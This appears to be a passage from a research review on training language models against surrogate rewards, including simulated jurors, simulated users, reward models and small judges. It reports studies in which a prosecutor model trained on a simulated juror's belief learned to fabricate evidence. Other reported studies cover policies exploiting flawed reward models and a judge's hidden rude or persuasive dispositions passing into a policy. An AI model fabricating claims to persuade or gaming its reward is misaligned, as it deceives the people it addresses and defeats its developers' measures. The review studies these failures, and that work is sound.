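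Jiang and colleagues used clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which they considered too rare to measure precisely. The reward for a click is the same whether an accurate description or a false promise prompted it. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, customers rated a misleading chatbot highly until they learned what they had bought, and people click on an ad even earlier, before they buy anything. The published results cover clicks, views and the number of ads and variations, but not whether the texts were accurate or whether buyers were satisfied.

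### Rewarding belief in simulated listeners

Both reward models needed a great many real responses, so simulating the listener is an attractive alternative. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, did this with criminal trials at London's Old Bailey from 1674 to 1913. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. A larger Qwen model played a juror and stated a probability of convicting after each of three arguments. The reward was the total rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

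Before training, a prosecutor model with four billion parameters raised the probability of conviction by an average of 0.49 among jurors who began at 0.1. After 100 training steps, it raised the probability by 0.86, to about 0.96. Over the same training, fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. In one case, from 1804, a man had killed someone in Hammersmith during a ghost scare. One fabricated claim was that nobody had reported seeing a phantom on the night of the killing, which the evidence did not establish.

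Fabrication also increased in two settings not used in training, one about selling a house and one about nutrition. In the trials, it was more common with jurors who started at 0.1 than with those who started at 0.5. Honest methods could also raise the reward, since logical arguments were associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward did not favour them over invented evidence.

Some of the fabrication seems to have been unintentional. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether fabricated claims were true, later versions were worse at recognising them as unsupported. The best remedy they found combined instructions about acceptable strategies, a few honest examples and a penalty for misleading or coercive methods. Such a penalty requires a reliable way to detect fabrication, which was fairly easy here because there was a fixed list of evidence, but most political conversations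 and advertisements have no such list.

In *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) computed the reward from the probabilities a simulated listener gives to its answers. After each reply, their system makes a temporary copy of the conversation and asks the listener three yes-or-no questions, such as whether it is now more open to the proposal. It reads the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from the listener model, which Band and colleagues couldn't do with Claude. It subtracts the probability of "no" from that of "yes" for each question and averages the three results. The reward for a turn is half the change in this average, so a rise from −0.2 to 0.4 gives a reward of 0.3.

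Training added this reward to a larger one for the final decision. The trained policy won full acceptance in 52.5% of new scenarios, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained without the questions and 25.8% for the best untrained model. The method gives useful feedback at every turn with little extra computation. But none of the three questions asks whether the persuader's claims are true or the proposal would be good for the listener.

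Both papers measured persuasion only on simulated listeners, so we don't know whether the fabricated evidence would have convinced a human jury. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that telling a model to invent evidence made it more persuasive, so the simulated juror may have been unusually easy to fool. Their much smaller loss of accuracy doesn't show that learning from real people prevents fabrication. Choosing among 12 replies is much weaker optimisation than 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and the projects also used different models and measures of accuracy.

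A simulated juror already states a probability, so developers could use a forecast-based reward whenever they know the true answer. This would discourage overstatement, as in the earlier bluffing example. If the accused is guilty in 70% of cases, a prosecutor who always moves the juror from 0.5 to 0.96 would earn a lower average reward than one who says nothing. Developers could compare the two rewards directly in the house-selling setting, because it includes the true value of each feature the seller describes.

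## Assistants trained with simulated users and tested with people

In Wei and colleagues' trials, the simulated juror both listened to the prosecutor and supplied the reward. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, split these jobs between different models. A simulated user wrote the human side of a conversation with an assistant, and two other models scored the assistant's helpfulness to provide the reward. Suh and colleagues changed only the simulated user, then asked people which of the resulting assistants they preferred.

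### Changing only the simulated user

Suh and colleagues trained the assistant from a small open model, Qwen2.5 3B, and based all the simulated users in the main comparison on Qwen2.5 14B, a larger model in the same family. For the simplest simulated user, they prompted the model to play a human with a certain goal, to be vague at first and to make occasional mistakes. Most earlier projects of this kind used such a prompt, since it requires no human data. For the other main version, they fine-tuned the model on the users' side of 268,636 real conversations with ChatGPT from WildChat, a public collection. It learned to predict what a user would write next and when the user would leave.

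Each training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations of up to five turns. The judges knew the user's goal, while the assistant had to work it out from the messages. Training with the prompted user appeared successful, as the assistant's average score in conversations with that user rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100.

### What people preferred

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people online and assigned each to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement. Participants picked a subject from a list and wrote with help from two unnamed assistants for at least five turns. At each turn they saw two replies side by side, chose one and continued from it. Ties count as half a win in the table.

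| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with prompted user, against starting model | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9 |
| Trained with fine-tuned user, against starting model | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8 |
| Trained with fine-tuned user, against trained with prompted user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1 |

So the assistant trained with the prompted user gained 20 points with that user but showed no detectable gain with people. Training with the fine-tuned user produced a modest gain with people, with the starting model still winning about two comparisons in five. Participants often called this second assistant's replies natural and personal, and described the first assistant's as stiff and heavy on bullet points.

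Because each conversation continued from the chosen reply, each assistant usually built on text that the other had partly written. The study therefore measured the quality of individual replies better than the ability to guide a whole conversation. The choice of writing as the task also favoured the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user. On an automatic benchmark, that assistant met 12.9 percentage points more requirements than the other in creative writing, but the two did not differ significantly in mathematics or coding.

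### Real openings, personas and size

Of the assistants trained with prompted users, people tested only the one trained with the simplest. The fine-tuned user also had an advantage besides its fine-tuning, because its conversations opened with a real person's first message, while the simplest prompted user invented its own. To separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of real openings, Suh and colleagues built a prompted user that started from real openings, and another that also received a random persona, such as an impatient person or a careless typist.

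The comparison of the assistants used WildBench, which contains 1,024 conversations with real requests. The assistant writes the next reply, and other models, which did not supply the training reward, check the reply against about 11 requirements. The table gives the share of requirements met, followed by the training judges' scores for each assistant's conversations with three of the simulated users.

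| Assistant trained with | WildBench | Score with prompted user | Score with fine-tuned user | Score with second fine-tuned user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (starting model) | 51.1% | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Prompted user | 53.6% | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| Prompted user, real openings | 56.6% | 87.6 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| Prompted user, real openings and personas | 57.7% | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Fine-tuned user | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

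Adding real openings to the prompted user raised the assistant's WildBench score by 3.0 points. Personas added another 1.1, which could be chance, and switching to the fine-tuned user added 3.8 more. These gains make up the 7.9-point gap between the two trained assistants that people compared, so real openings probably explain part of people's preference too. A developer can add real openings without fine-tuning the simulated user. The setups ranked in the same order when Suh and colleagues repeated the experiment with an assistant half the size.

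A larger fine-tuned user produced a better assistant. The assistant trained with a 32-billion-parameter user beat the one trained with a 14-billion-parameter user 56.8% of the time (margin of error 2.8 points). Suh and colleagues report no significant gain from enlarging the prompted user and conclude that the two types of user respond to size in fundamentally different ways. Their own figures make this doubtful. When the prompted user was Qwen3, a newer model, the assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter version beat the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter version 53.3% of the time (margin of error 2.7 points), a small but significant gain.

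Training on real conversations also helped without a simulator. Suh and colleagues trained another assistant to write single replies to conversations from WildChat, with the same judges scoring the replies. This assistant met 61.0% of the WildBench requirements. WildBench suits this method because it also asks for one reply to a fixed conversation. In simulated conversations, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user stayed slightly ahead. Still, much of the benefit seems to come from exposure to what real users write, so a developer with a good collection of conversations should try the simpler method first.

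### Testing with an unseen simulator

All four trained assistants score almost equally well with the basic prompted user, but their scores span nearly ten points with the fine-tuned user. The last column is the fairest test because no assistant had trained with that simulated user. Suh and colleagues fine-tuned it on separate conversations, mostly with newer models. In this test, the assistants rank in the same order as on WildBench, and the one trained with the fine-tuned user clearly outscores the one trained with the basic prompted user, as it did with people.

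This check reproduces the failure only in part. With the unseen user, the assistant trained with the prompted user still scores 12 points above the starting model, although people had no preference between the two. The lead probably persists because the same judges scored both the training and this test, so an assistant that has learned what they like keeps its advantage whoever the user is. On WildBench, where different models did the judging, the assistant's lead over the starting model was only 2.5 points. A developer who uses this check should therefore replace the judges as well as the simulated user.

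### Why cooperative users teach less

Language models prompted to act as users tend to write clear, helpful follow-ups, so an assistant trained with them gets little practice with users who are confused, impatient or change their minds.

A made-up example shows how training can then raise the reward without helping people. Suppose an assistant scores 7 with every user before training. Training could produce one style that scores 9 with clear users and 4 with vague ones, or another that scores 8.5 and 7. If 95% of prompted users are clear, the first style averages 8.75 and the second 8.43, so training favours the first. If only 60% of real users are clear, the first style averages 7.0, the same as before training, and the second averages 7.9. Training with the right mix of simulated users would have produced the second style, which scores nearly as well as the first with prompted users, just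 as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned user does in the table.

Suh and colleagues found a sign of this in longer conversations when they compared that assistant with the one trained on a prompted user with real openings. The difference between their scores grew as conversations went on with the fine-tuned user, whose later messages are harder to answer, but stayed about the same with the prompted user.

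### How simulated users differ from people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the differences in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles airline and shop customers. They then put 31 language models in the same role, with the same agent.

As a simulated customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, and 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. Simulated customers also tended to give names, order numbers and dates at once, while a person might start by just asking for help with a return. When the agent made a mistake, people were more likely to complain, and models more often just tried another approach. Most general-purpose models therefore made the agent's job easier. It succeeded 63.6% of the time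 with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers.

Here, a fine-tuned simulator resembled human customers less than the best prompted model did. UserLM-8B, which its developers fine-tuned on WildChat much as Suh and colleagues did, scored 62.0 for resemblance, compared with 76.0 for the prompted model and 92.7 for separate groups of people scored against one another. UserLM-8B put nearly twice as many identifying details in each message as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. WildChat users mostly chat freely about their own requests, so training on their messages is poor preparation for following a page of instructions about a flight booking. The advantage of fine-tuning probably depends on having data from the kind of conversation the simulator will imitate.

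Better instructions do not easily fix the problem either. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote a prompt to correct the differences they had found, some habits became more like people's, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

The choice of simulator can also change test results. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's shop tasks and changed only the simulated customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when one version of Anthropic's Sonnet played the customer and 75.9% when a later version did.

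They then had people in four countries do 18 of the tasks, chosen so that the agent's success rate with simulated customers averaged 50%. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English, close to the simulated rate, but 39.4% of the time with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A developer who relied on the simulation would not have seen that the agent served speakers of African American Vernacular English worse.

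Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulation made the hardest tasks look too hard and moderately difficult ones too easy, but their method exaggerates this effect. They graded difficulty by the agent's success in five simulated runs and used the same runs as the simulated result. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task fails all five runs about a third of the time, so some tasks were in the hardest group by chance. Chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since people succeeded on 30.8% of the tasks in that group.

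The reasons for failure also differed. The researchers sampled 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures and 24.5% of the human ones. In the human conversations, the customer usually caused the problem, often through a misunderstanding or an incomplete request. Training against simulated customers would give an agent fewer chances to learn to prevent such failures.

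### Users who leave information out

One response is to make simulated users less forthcoming. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each sentence of a simulated customer's reply a 40% chance of being replaced by a note that it was inaudible. On a set of shop tasks, an assistant trained with fully audible customers succeeded 53.9% of the time with such customers and 41.2% when sentences were missing. An assistant trained with missing sentences did no better when sentences were missing, succeeding 39.2% of the time. On a set of booking tasks, the success rate was 74.6% after training with fully audible customers and 74.8% after training with missing sentences. Telling the assistant that replies might be incomplete made it ask five times as often after a gap, but didn't noticeably raise its success rate.

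Ordinary training adds to the difficulty by giving every message in a conversation the same credit, so a well-timed question about a missing date gets no more than a repeated search that fails. Bao and colleagues had the assistant keep a private note of what the task required and what was still missing. They used these notes to find points in different attempts where the situation was the same, then gave extra credit to the messages that led to better results from there. On the booking tasks, success with incomplete replies rose to 81.5%. On the shop tasks, the same model beat the best alternative by only one point, which is within the noise. All the users were simulated, and their "inaudible" notes are a much clearer warning than a real person's silence.

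One project has shown that training an assistant with a prompted simulated user that withholds information can produce gains for people. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) started with detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between 1 and 15 details from each, and turned the rest into a short request for a picture. A simulated user had the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant then wrote its own description, and the reward was the share of hidden details it contained, so recovering seven out of ten earned 0.7.

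Training raised that share from 27.7% to 78.2% when the assistant could ask one question per hidden detail. The share stayed at about 14% when it could ask nothing, so the assistant had learned to ask better questions, not just to guess. In 456 sessions, 76 people then tried to recreate a picture they had been shown, and they could stop the questions whenever they liked. With the trained assistant, the generated images matched the target significantly better than with the original model, and people answered fewer questions and spent less time.

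The simulated user had an easy task here, since it only had to look up a detail in a description. The reward was also closely tied to facts, because a model checked whether each detail was present rather than judging how helpful the conversation had been. Under those conditions, realistic behaviour may matter little. For example, training with simulated users who lost patience gave no advantage even when the assistant was tested with impatient users. It recovered 65.9% of the details, against 69.1% for the assistant trained with patient users. Pranav M R and colleagues did not try a fine-tuned simulated user, which might have done better still.

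### Simulated users that supply the reward

With the simulated users described so far, another model did the scoring. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026), in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, trained simulated users that rate each of the assistant's replies from 1 to 5 before answering it, which makes them more like a surrogate reader. They learned to rate from estimates by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro of how satisfied each user was in WildChat conversations, not from people's own ratings.

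Naous and colleagues checked the result on 909 other conversations that people had rated themselves. Ratings from a trained simulated user with four billion parameters had a correlation of 0.384 with people's ratings, compared with 0.244 for a prompted model of the same size. At 27 billion parameters, the correlations were 0.383 for the trained user and 0.343 for the prompted model. The best trained user had a correlation of 0.401, which accounts for only about 16% of the variation in people's ratings. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1, when prompted to rate conversations, overrated how human the agent seemed by more than half the length of the scale.

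Using the trained user's ratings as the reward worked about as well as using a separate judge's and cut the computation by more than half. But fine-tuning the simulated user helped much less than it did for Suh and colleagues. With a separate judge and real openings for both the prompted and fine-tuned users, switching to the fine-tuned one raised an assistant's WildBench result from 39.8% to 40.6%. Suh and colleagues started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter assistant and found a rise from 37.8% to 42.9%. The two studies used different simulators and judges, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. Naous and colleagues did not test their assistants with people.

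### A reader who responds once

A surrogate reader has a simpler task than a simulated user. In Band and colleagues' training, the policy writes a paragraph, the reader makes a forecast from it, and the exchange ends. The policy never has to answer the reader, so the situations in which it practises depend on the training questions rather than on the reader. The reader's mistakes also cannot accumulate over later turns. But they directly affect the reward, whereas a sensible judge can still score an assistant fairly after a simulated user sends an unrealistic message.

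A model told to read literally is like the cooperative user. It will use every percentage and notice a qualification in the last sentence, while a person in a hurry may stop after the first sentence. Training a policy only with this careful reader does little to reward putting the most important number first. Fine-tuning the surrogate on forecasts from ordinary readers, some of them in a hurry, would reward that order. The results of Suh and colleagues support using human data in this way, but their 58.1% win rate measures which replies people liked, not how much more accurate anyone's forecasts would become.

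The test with an unseen simulator would work for surrogate readers almost unchanged, with little extra work. Developers could train a second surrogate on forecasts from different readers, keep it out of the policy's training, and use it to score each saved copy of the policy. If the policy's gain is much smaller with the second surrogate, the policy has probably been exploiting the first. Developers would score forecasts against the true answers instead of using judges, which removes the problem that made the assistant trained with the prompted user look 12 points better than it seemed to people. The second set of forecasts should come from people, because two surrogates trained on Claude's forecasts would share its misreadings.

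## How accurate a surrogate must be

A developer can't approve a surrogate on an accuracy threshold alone, because the harm an error does depends on which texts it affects and whether the policy can produce more of them. Meta's reward model picked the better advertisement in only about 57% of new pairs, yet training against it probably raised clicks. Training against a fixed copy of Hong and colleagues' reward model for mathematics cut the policy's accuracy by 16 points, even though the reward model was right about 90% of the time. The two percentages come from different tests and aren't directly comparable.

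### Selection with random errors

Best-of-n selection is the simplest case. Suppose, as in the earlier example of random noise, that a surrogate's score is the text's true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed. A text that scores z standard deviations above average then has a true quality that is on average ρz standard deviations above average, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. The highest of 12 scores averages 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing that text raises quality by an average of 1.63 standard deviations with a perfect surrogate and 0.6 × 1.63, or 0.98, with a surrogate whose correlation is 0.6. The share of the possible gain that selection keeps equals the correlation, whatever the number of candidates.

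| Correlation with quality | Pairs ranked correctly | Gain from best of 12 | Candidates needed for a gain of 1.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.49 | about 20 million |
| 0.6 | 70% | 0.98 | about 180 |
| 0.9 | 86% | 1.47 | 18 |

In this model, low accuracy makes improvement expensive but never makes the text worse.

The surrogate's correlation with quality has to hold among drafts that answer the same question, because those are the drafts that compete. Suppose three quarters of the variation in quality comes from some questions being easier than others, and the surrogate captures only that part. Its overall correlation with quality would be 0.87, but using it to choose among drafts for any one question would gain nothing. In Band and colleagues' test, the correlation of 0.626 between people's confidence and Claude's has this limitation because it compares paragraphs about different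 questions.

### When the errors collect at the top

The model's assumptions fail in two ways that matter. First, errors may be heavy-tailed, meaning the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1, and the chance of an error above x is 1/x³ for x of at least 1. Going from 12 candidates to 10,000 raises the median of the largest error from 2.6 to 24, but raises the best true quality only from about 1.6 to 3.9. With 10,000 candidates, the top score is almost entirely error, and the winning text is on average only about 0.17 standard deviations better than a random one.

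Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a KL penalty can't be relied on to prevent this. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to its starting model, by very occasionally writing hugely overrated texts. In the example above, a policy that writes texts with errors above 100 in 1% of cases raises its average score by at least 1 and moves only 0.08 nats from the starting model. If it writes texts with errors above 10,000 in 0.01% of cases, it also gains at least 1 but moves only 0.002 nats.

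This failure can happen only when scores have no upper limit. A logarithmic score can't exceed 0, so no paragraph can earn an enormous reward for a policy trained on a surrogate reader. Reward models with unlimited scores are at greater risk, although Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in the two open ones they tested. When they searched for text that one of these models would score too highly, the best they found was so improbable that writing it 1% of the time would have moved the policy 13 nats and raised its reward by less than 0.03.

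Errors may also depend on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the surrogate is exact for very good and very bad texts, but for texts within one standard deviation of average quality it adds random errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, and the overall correlation between score and quality is 0.52. The table compares this surrogate with one that has the same correlation but independent normal errors.

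| Texts selected | Average quality, errors on middling texts | Average quality, independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Score above 2 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Score above 4 | 0.32 | 1.26 |

Raising the score threshold improves the selection in one case and worsens it in the other. A text that scores above 4 is nearly always a middling one with a lucky score, because excellent texts are so rare. Kwa and colleagues had proved that independent, light-tailed errors would not cause the falling quality in Gao and colleagues' over-optimisation curves, so they suspect that dependence of this general kind does.

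In both examples the errors occur by chance. Reinforcement learning is riskier because the policy can learn to favor wordings that cause them.

### Low average error and a bad policy

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that a surrogate's low average error guarantees little about the policy trained on it. The paper measures error as the average gap between the surrogate's reward and the true reward on the kind of data used to train the surrogate, divided by the true reward's range. It measures the policy's performance by regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst.

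Their main theorem shows that if the data gives every option some chance of appearing, a small enough error guarantees low regret. It also shows that for any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions on which a surrogate with an error that small can still lead to a policy with high regret.

The reason is easiest to see when a policy picks one text from a list. Let ε be the surrogate's average error and m the probability of the rarest text in the data. The errors on any two texts can't add up to more than ε/m, or the average would exceed ε. The text the surrogate rates highest is therefore at most ε/m worse than the truly best one. But the surrogate can still choose a bad text if that text's probability in the data is below ε. It can score every other text exactly, rate this one as the best, and still have an average error below ε. If there are more than 1/ε bad texts, at least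 one of them must be this rare, whatever data the developer collects.

The reassuring half is of little use for language, because ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can form about 10⁴⁵ different texts. As a result, m is close to zero and there are far more than 1/ε bad texts.

Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when training penalises the policy for moving away from its starting model. Suppose one in 1,000 of the starting model's texts is a point worse than the rest, but the surrogate rates it a point better. The surrogate's average error is only 0.002 points. With the KL coefficient of 0.1 that Band and colleagues used, ideal training multiplies the odds of a bad text by exp(10), or about 22,000, so bad texts make up 96% of the trained policy's output.

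The theorem is a worst-case result. It proves that a harmful surrogate with low error exists, but the gains that reached people in several of the earlier experiments show that ordinary training often doesn't produce one. Even so, low error on old text can't guarantee that training on a surrogate will help real readers. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Duan and colleagues studied a related failure, in which a reward model learned alongside one policy is reused to train a new policy from scratch. Good results with the first policy didn't show that the reward model had captured the intended behaviour.

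### Accurate scores that teach slowly

A surrogate can also rank every text correctly and still train a model poorly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to low reward variance, which means that the surrogate gives similar scores to the texts the current policy is likely to write.

Suppose a policy writes one of two drafts, the better one with probability p, and the surrogate scores the better draft higher by Δ. The average reward then rises at a rate of p(1 − p)Δ as training increases the log-odds of writing the better draft. The surrogate ranks the drafts accurately whenever Δ is positive, but the policy starts learning a hundred times more slowly if Δ is 0.01 instead of 1.

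Suppose a clearer paragraph would raise people's probability for the true answer from 0.6 to 0.8, but would raise the surrogate's only from 0.70 to 0.71. The surrogate ranks the two paragraphs correctly, but the reward rises by 0.014 instead of 0.288. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, even ideal training would then multiply the odds of the clearer paragraph by only 1.15 instead of about 18. The persuasion experiments may have had too little variety among the candidate replies, whereas here the drafts differ but the surrogate's forecasts barely change.

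Razin and colleagues prove that the minimum time needed for a given improvement is proportional to one over the cube root of the variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times as long. They also prove, for a simplified policy, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast if it scores one good text far above the rest. The best reward model for training also differs from policy to policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's texts but similar scores to another's.

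They tested this by training a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, using a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five weaker reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own texts and other models' texts. They also squeezed the true reward's scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows four of the seven rewards they compared.

| Reward | Variance | Pairs ranked correctly, policy's texts | Pairs ranked correctly, other texts |
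|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's texts | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on other texts | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward improved the policy significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the training questions, a weaker reward model worked better than the true reward. Across the six reward models, leaving out the true reward, the true improvement after one pass correlated at 0.834 with variance and at −0.283 with accuracy on the policy's own texts. It correlated most strongly with the average of variance and accuracy, at 0.940. These figures only illustrate the theory, because six reward models are very few for a correlation and one of them, the squeezed reward, was built to be an extreme case.

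Accuracy matters more in longer runs, where the true reward levelled off sooner under the weaker models and sometimes fell. It also matters more for best-of-n selection, which uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always best there.

### Small judges in a fixed test and in training

Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar mismatch when they used small language models as judges. The judges check a science answer against about seven criteria, such as whether it uses the right formula, and the weighted results make up the reward.

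Most of the judges were probes. A probe leaves a language model unchanged and adds a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations after it has processed the question, answer and criterion. The classifier learned from GPT-4o's verdicts, much as Band and colleagues' surrogate learned from Claude's forecasts. One other judge had no such training and wrote its verdicts as text. Xie and colleagues first measured how well each judge matched GPT-4o on a fixed set of answers, using macro-F1, a score that is 1 for perfect agreement. They then used each judge to train the same policy, and GPT-4o scored the results. Before training, the policy scored 0.232.

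| Judge | Agreement on fixed answers | Trained policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Probe, 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Probe, 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Probe, 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Written verdicts, 8 billion | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The probe that did best on the fixed answers trained the worst policy. Xie and colleagues looked at eight groups of four answers from late in each run. The largest probe scored every answer above 0.95, and its scores within a group typically differed by only 0.0005, compared with 0.032 for the 1.7-billion-parameter probe.

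Low variance probably harmed this policy in a different way from the slow learning that Razin and colleagues describe. The training algorithm normally divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so tiny differences can still produce full-sized updates, but differences in the fourth decimal place may be mostly noise. One of the resulting answers consisted partly of repeated formatting debris and scored zero with GPT-4o.

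The ranking of the judges is uncertain because each row comes from one training run and 100 test questions. The 95% intervals for the best and worst policies, 0.573 to 0.708 and 0.432 to 0.575, just overlap. It is safer to conclude that the fixed test did not predict the best judge than that large probes are bad to train against.

In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of answers, people preferred the answer from the policy trained with the best judge in 72 pairs and the untrained policy's answer in 6. The rest were tied or unclear. The annotators were members of the research team, and they didn't compare policies trained with different judges.

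### Realistic partners and useful ones

In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) found that a simulated person's realism poorly predicts how useful it is for training, although developers often judge simulated people by their realism. They built eight models of motorway drivers and six of people handing over an object. Some models followed fixed rules, others learned from recordings, and two of the driver models steered and braked at random. They trained a self-driving policy with each driver model and a policy for a robot's receiving hand with each handover model. They then tested each policy with every type of simulated person, newly fitted to separate recordings.

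They then tested how well each common measure of realism would have worked for choosing a model. A regret of 0 means that the model with the best score on the measure trained the best policy, and 1 means that it trained the worst. One measure compares the distributions of features such as speed and acceleration with those in the recordings. Averaged over its features, its regret was 0.00 for driving and 1.00 for handovers. The researchers also tried 14 versions of the Fréchet distance, another common measure, and the worst handover partner had the best score on all of them.

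Unrealistic simulated drivers could still be useful for training. Drivers that learned from recordings crashed in 45% to 63% of simulations, while rule-based drivers almost never crashed. Yet policies trained with the learned drivers coped better with unfamiliar traffic, perhaps because practice with difficult drivers prepared them for more situations. Difficulty alone wasn't enough, though, since policies trained with random drivers, which crashed in more than 90% of simulations, performed poorly.

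Training with the correct model of the test conditions didn't always produce the best policy. Against one type of rule-based driver, a policy trained with that same type earned an average reward of 26.9, and policies trained with five of the other types earned more.

All the tests used simulated people, so they can't show which policy real drivers would be safest around. Suh and colleagues tested with real people, who preferred the assistant trained with the more realistic simulated user. Realism may matter more when a simulated partner's mistakes make the task too easy, as happens with cooperative simulated users, than when they make it harder. A surrogate reader's mistakes are less likely to be useful than a driving partner's, because the surrogate's reading determines the reward.

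### Where the probability comes from

A model sometimes scores poorly because of how developers extract its judgements, even though it can judge better. In Xie and colleagues' test, the same 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.443 when it wrote its verdicts, 0.449 when they used its probabilities for the words "Yes" and "No", and 0.835 when they used a probe.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a hidden version of this problem in a task much like a surrogate reader's. One model condensed a passage into a note of at most 32 words, and a reader model used only the note to answer a multiple-choice question. A forecasting model saw the note and the question and had to predict how many of 100 such readers would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The researchers computed the forecast from the probabilities the model gave to those five numbers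 as the start of its reply.

The model usually began by answering the multiple-choice question itself. In one case it gave the letter A a probability of almost 1, leaving about five parts in a trillion for the five numbers together. Rescaling the five probabilities to add up to 1, the usual next step, produces a forecast that looks normal even though it is based on almost none of the model's probability.

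The researchers fixed this by starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" and reading the probabilities for what came next. They measured accuracy as the chance that a reader who succeeded had received a higher forecast than one who failed. Guessing would score 0.5. The average over three models rose from 0.493 to 0.615. The models themselves hadn't changed, so a developer who saw only the first figure might have wrongly concluded that they couldn't predict readers at all.

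The corrected forecasts were still poor, with an average Brier score of 0.254, slightly worse than the 0.250 from always forecasting 50%. They carried some information about which notes would work, but the probabilities were badly calibrated, and a forecast-based reward needs forecasts that are both informative and calibrated. Because the reader was a model, the test doesn't show how well this method predicts people.

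Guo and colleagues recommend checking how much probability falls on the permitted answers before rescaling, and reading what the model would have written without that restriction. They also warn that the first token can't distinguish two options that begin with the same token. Band and colleagues trained ForecastProbs to output a probability, which should avoid this problem. Anyone who instead prompts a general model and reads its probabilities for "yes" and "no" should check for it.

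### Traits that travel through the scores

A surrogate can pass on something that accuracy tests aren't designed to detect. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) gave a judge a hidden preference, for instance by telling it that it loved elephants. The policy wrote only invented syllables or lists of numbers, and its reward was the log probability the judge assigned to each text. The policy never saw anything the judge wrote. The researchers then measured whether the policy favoured elephants more than a matching policy whose judge loved a different animal.

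The researchers tried 48 combinations of model, animals, type of text and way of creating the preference. Two failed a validity check, and in 17 the preference passed to the policy, with a false discovery rate of 5%. In two combinations, they scored each text with both judges and removed only the part of the reward on which the judges differed. The preference then no longer passed to the policy, although the policy changed just as much in other respects.

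The effects were small. The relative probability of the two animals' names typically differed by about 7% between the matching policies. When the researchers asked for a favourite animal, the answers shifted detectably in only two combinations, and neither shift would remain significant after correcting for the number of tests.

The same method could pass on more harmful traits. When the judge favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers, the policy's manner had shifted by the end of training in six of twelve combinations, although it still wrote only syllables or numbers. It shifted towards the judge's disposition in four of these and away from it in two.

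Differences between judges accounted for only a few per cent of the variation in reward, so two surrogates could look equally accurate but pass on different traits. The main results come from judges built on the same model as the policy. Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any single combination when the judge came from another model family.

Band and colleagues built ForecastProbs from the policy's own weights, which resembles the riskier arrangement. But their reward depended on the true answer to a trivia question, not on the surrogate's rating of how natural the text was, so an irrelevant preference could affect it less. Nobody has tested whether a surrogate reader passes on traits in this way. Building the surrogate from a different model family would be a simple precaution.

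### What to measure

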